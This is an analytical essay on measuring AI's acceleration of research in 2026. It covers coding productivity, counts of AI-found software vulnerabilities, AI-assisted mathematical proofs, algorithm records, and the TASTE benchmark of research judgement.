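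Researchers are now trying to estimate AI's effect on productivity without asking anyone to stop using it. METR's *Notes* describe one attempt, which used 5,305 transcripts of METR staff working with Claude Code to estimate an upper limit on the gains. In another, from July 2026, Thomas Kwa starts from Anthropic's statement that its contributors merge eight times as much code a day as before AI. He argues that, under standard economic assumptions, this makes individual researchers more than twice as productive. Productivity rises much less than code output, presumably because writing code is only part of research and people use AI to write code for jobs that were not worth doing before. Measuring AI's usefulness by code output would therefore overstate it by several times.

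### Discoveries in security, mathematics and algorithms

Every question in an ordinary benchmark has an answer that somebody already knows. In April 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel could still ask why models that had memorised almost every known fact had not made a single discovery. By the summer of 2026 they had made many. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), by Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush, uses public records of discoveries to examine whether the total rate of discovery changed around January 2026. AI agents gathered and analysed the data, and Cunningham and Rush warn that some mistakes probably remain.

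They found the clearest change in computer security. The table counts newly disclosed vulnerabilities, meaning flaws that an attacker could use.

| Software | Whole of 2025 | 2026, up to the date shown | Share in 2026 credited at least partly to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| cURL, a tool for transferring data | 9 | 36 (24 June) | 42% |
| OpenSSL, an encryption library | 6 | 39 (5 August) | at least 46% |
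| Firefox | 210 | 342 (4 August) | 11% |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 (11 August) | 1.3% |

The rise in known vulnerabilities is too steep to be chance, but it overstates the increase in danger or safety. In cURL, 12 of the 15 flaws credited to AI had the lowest severity rating, compared with 10 of the other 21. In the first half of 2026, the number of known vulnerabilities grew 45% over the previous half-year, while the number that attackers had exploited grew 10%, though exploitation can follow months or years later. The small share of Microsoft flaws credited to AI may mean that finders don't report their tools, or that companies were searching harder. Anthropic alone had offered up to $100 million in free use of Claude Mythos Preview for finding and fixing flaws.

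METR found that progress in mathematics has probably sped up, but it found no good way to measure this. New combinatorics papers on arXiv, where mathematicians post their work, averaged 368 a month in 2025, then rose from 377 in January 2026 to 743 in July, but more papers don't necessarily mean more discoveries. Progress on famous lists of open problems is harder to inflate, but the lists are almost too short to be useful. By August, AI had helped to settle three problems on the five lists METR checked, including the Jacobian conjecture, which Claude Fable and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, disproved in three or more dimensions.

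Progress in algorithms showed no clear acceleration. METR tracked seven long-running records, such as the strength of the chess program Stockfish on fixed hardware, the speed of a commercial optimisation program, and the best proved limit on how fast a computer can multiply large matrices. Stockfish continued to gain about 50 rating points a year, as it has since 2013. Its developers credited a language model for only one of the thousands of changes to it, which made the program 0.6% faster.

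This finding bears most directly on compute counting, because half of the OOM a year that Aschenbrenner forecasts comes from better algorithms, and the acceleration he forecasts depends on AI finding them. One of the seven records is the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible on fixed hardware. Training time fell about 700-fold from 2019 to 2026. That is 2.8 OOMs, or about 0.4 a year, close to the 0.5 that Aschenbrenner assumed. AI had made five of the contributions by August 2026, but they account for a fairly small share of the improvement.

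METR had expected more and calls the result something of a puzzle. The companies may be making such discoveries without publishing them. They also limit what customers can do, and Anthropic restricted Claude Fable 5's help with building frontier models. Low spending may also explain the result, since nobody has put $100 million into making Stockfish stronger. Some of these records may also be close to a natural limit. The six improvements to the matrix-multiplication exponent since 2010 have lowered it by only 0.0024. METR's assessment at Anthropic in November, with access to private data, did find a faster pace of improvement, so the flat public records are weak evidence about progress inside a lab.

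### The mathematics of autumn 2026

METR's cautious verdict on mathematics was out of date within three months. In early October, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted full solutions to 63% of these and special cases for another 27%. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the results. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which the paper calls normal for research at this level. Each result took about three hours of computation, costing very roughly $100 to $1,000.

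OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems to the model, so by the company's count it solved about 6% of them fully and made some progress on about 9%. Both rates are much closer to GPT-6 Astra's 3% on FrontierMath Erdős than to its 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4. The comparison is rough because the problems and rules differed, but both results suggest that a top model had well below a one in ten chance of solving any one serious open problem at a cost of a few hundred dollars. The low rate still produced hundreds of results because OpenAI tried thousands of problems.

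Counting how many prominent open problems have been solved gives a better idea of the scale of progress. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them and finds that 32 of the 100 most-discussed were solved in the previous six months. That is more than were solved from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the previous record for a single year was four. At the new pace, 64 would be solved in a year, more than sixty times the earlier average of less than one.

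Mentions measure how much mathematicians talk about a problem, which is not quite the same as its importance. If the count includes recent papers, it would also favour problems that AI has just solved, because solutions prompt discussion. Neither effect could plausibly explain a sixtyfold rise. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples made up about a fifth of AI results and a quarter of human results in the past decade. Leech and colleagues found the same share for AI in OpenAI's release. These figures count against the view of some sceptics that AI succeeds mainly by searching for counterexamples, which a computer can do by brute force.

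On 20 November Alpöge released a proof, found with internal Claude models, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The hypothesis is on three of the lists METR had checked in August: David Hilbert's (1900), Stephen Smale's (1998) and the Millennium Prize list. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and Lean's community certified it as correct the next day. Alpöge says he guided the approach until Claude overtook him near the end. The proof shows that a model can carry an argument far beyond anything in its training data, but given his guidance, it doesn't show that a model would have chosen the right approach on its own.

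Scores on Tier 4 of FrontierMath rose steeply during 2026, and the wave of solutions began that summer. The scores were good reason to expect that models would start contributing to research, but they could not show how much. Even FrontierMath Erdős, which was designed to show this, gave little indication of it, because it measured what a model could do with a fixed budget and a single attempt, whereas discoveries come from the few attempts that succeed, however many fail.

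Extrapolating from the discoveries themselves has not worked well either. In August the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki expected almost all current questions, "say 99%", to be solved by the end of 2026. By early December about a third of the 100 most-discussed problems had been solved, which is extraordinary by any earlier standard but far below his forecast.

Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes the early AI results as an "existence proof" that AI can make highly significant contributions to research mathematics. Because results differ so much in significance, Epoch AI built a separate collection of open problems, with an editorial board of mathematicians to rank them. Across subjects, as METR notes, other scientists judge most scientific work qualitatively, not by a single number, and where a number exists, the problems are usually easy to check. Researchers can therefore measure acceleration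 mainly in fields where machines can check the work, and the record provides little evidence about biology or economics.

### Work that no program can mark

AI researchers have to decide which experiments are worth running, and those decisions can't be graded automatically. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this skill by asking models to pick the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. The best model agreed with expert judgments 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people and 50% for guessing.

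A score of 60% on 92 pairs is 55 right answers, nine more than the average from guessing. Guessing would produce a score at least that high about 4% of the time, and this was the best of several models, so luck may explain part of the score. The gap from the human score is harder to explain by luck. Sarah Wang repeated the test in November 2026 with newer models; two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

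These are among the models that have saturated nearly every other test in the past year. If each OOM of effective compute brought a similar gain in every kind of ability, scores on *TASTE* should have visibly improved between August and November. With so few pairs, a modest gain could have gone unnoticed, and the experts may share preferences unrelated to whether a proposal would work. But the result is what one would expect if RL improves the skills that labs can reward and leaves research judgement roughly as it was after pretraining.

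Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that a person or program can verify and on open-ended ones. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and take the automation of AI research seriously, but think that changes in people and organisations will set the pace of AI's effects. Much of the record supports their distinction. Scores in mathematics, contest programming and bug-fixing have risen enormously, while scores on *TASTE* have not changed and maintainers rejected half of the code that passed its tests.

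Mathematics blurs the line between verifiable and open-ended tasks, because a proof is easy to check but can be very open-ended to find. Claude was well ahead of Alpöge on the last stretch of the Riemann hypothesis proof, where it had no list of options to choose from. In 2024 a task counted as verifiable mostly if it had a short answer that a program could compare with a key. Lean has since extended automatic checking to general statements in much of mathematics. The line therefore moves whenever somebody finds a way to check more work, and a forecaster who treats it as fixed will underestimate AI on tasks that look open-ended today.

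Progress on METR's algorithm records, such as faster chess programs and shorter training runs, had not sped up by August, even though these results are about as easy to verify as anything in science. Easy checking seems to be necessary for the fastest gains but not enough to guarantee them. Money, the labs' interest in a field, and the remaining room for improvement must matter too.

The evidence that the gap between test scores and real ability is growing is weaker than the evidence that it exists. METR's estimate that acceptance lags further behind test scores each year is statistically fragile, and few other measurements track open-ended work over time. Tests like *TASTE* are rare and small because they need experts, who are expensive. Models could therefore be improving at open-ended work without the available measurements showing it.

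Research judgement may remain hard to train for some time. The only answer key for *TASTE* is the experts' preferences, which people match only about three-quarters of the time. Training a model to agree with the experts would teach it their mistakes along with their insight. To reward good judgement itself, a lab would have to carry out the proposals and see which ones worked. Each example would then take weeks of work and a great deal of computation, whereas marking a maths answer takes almost none of either.
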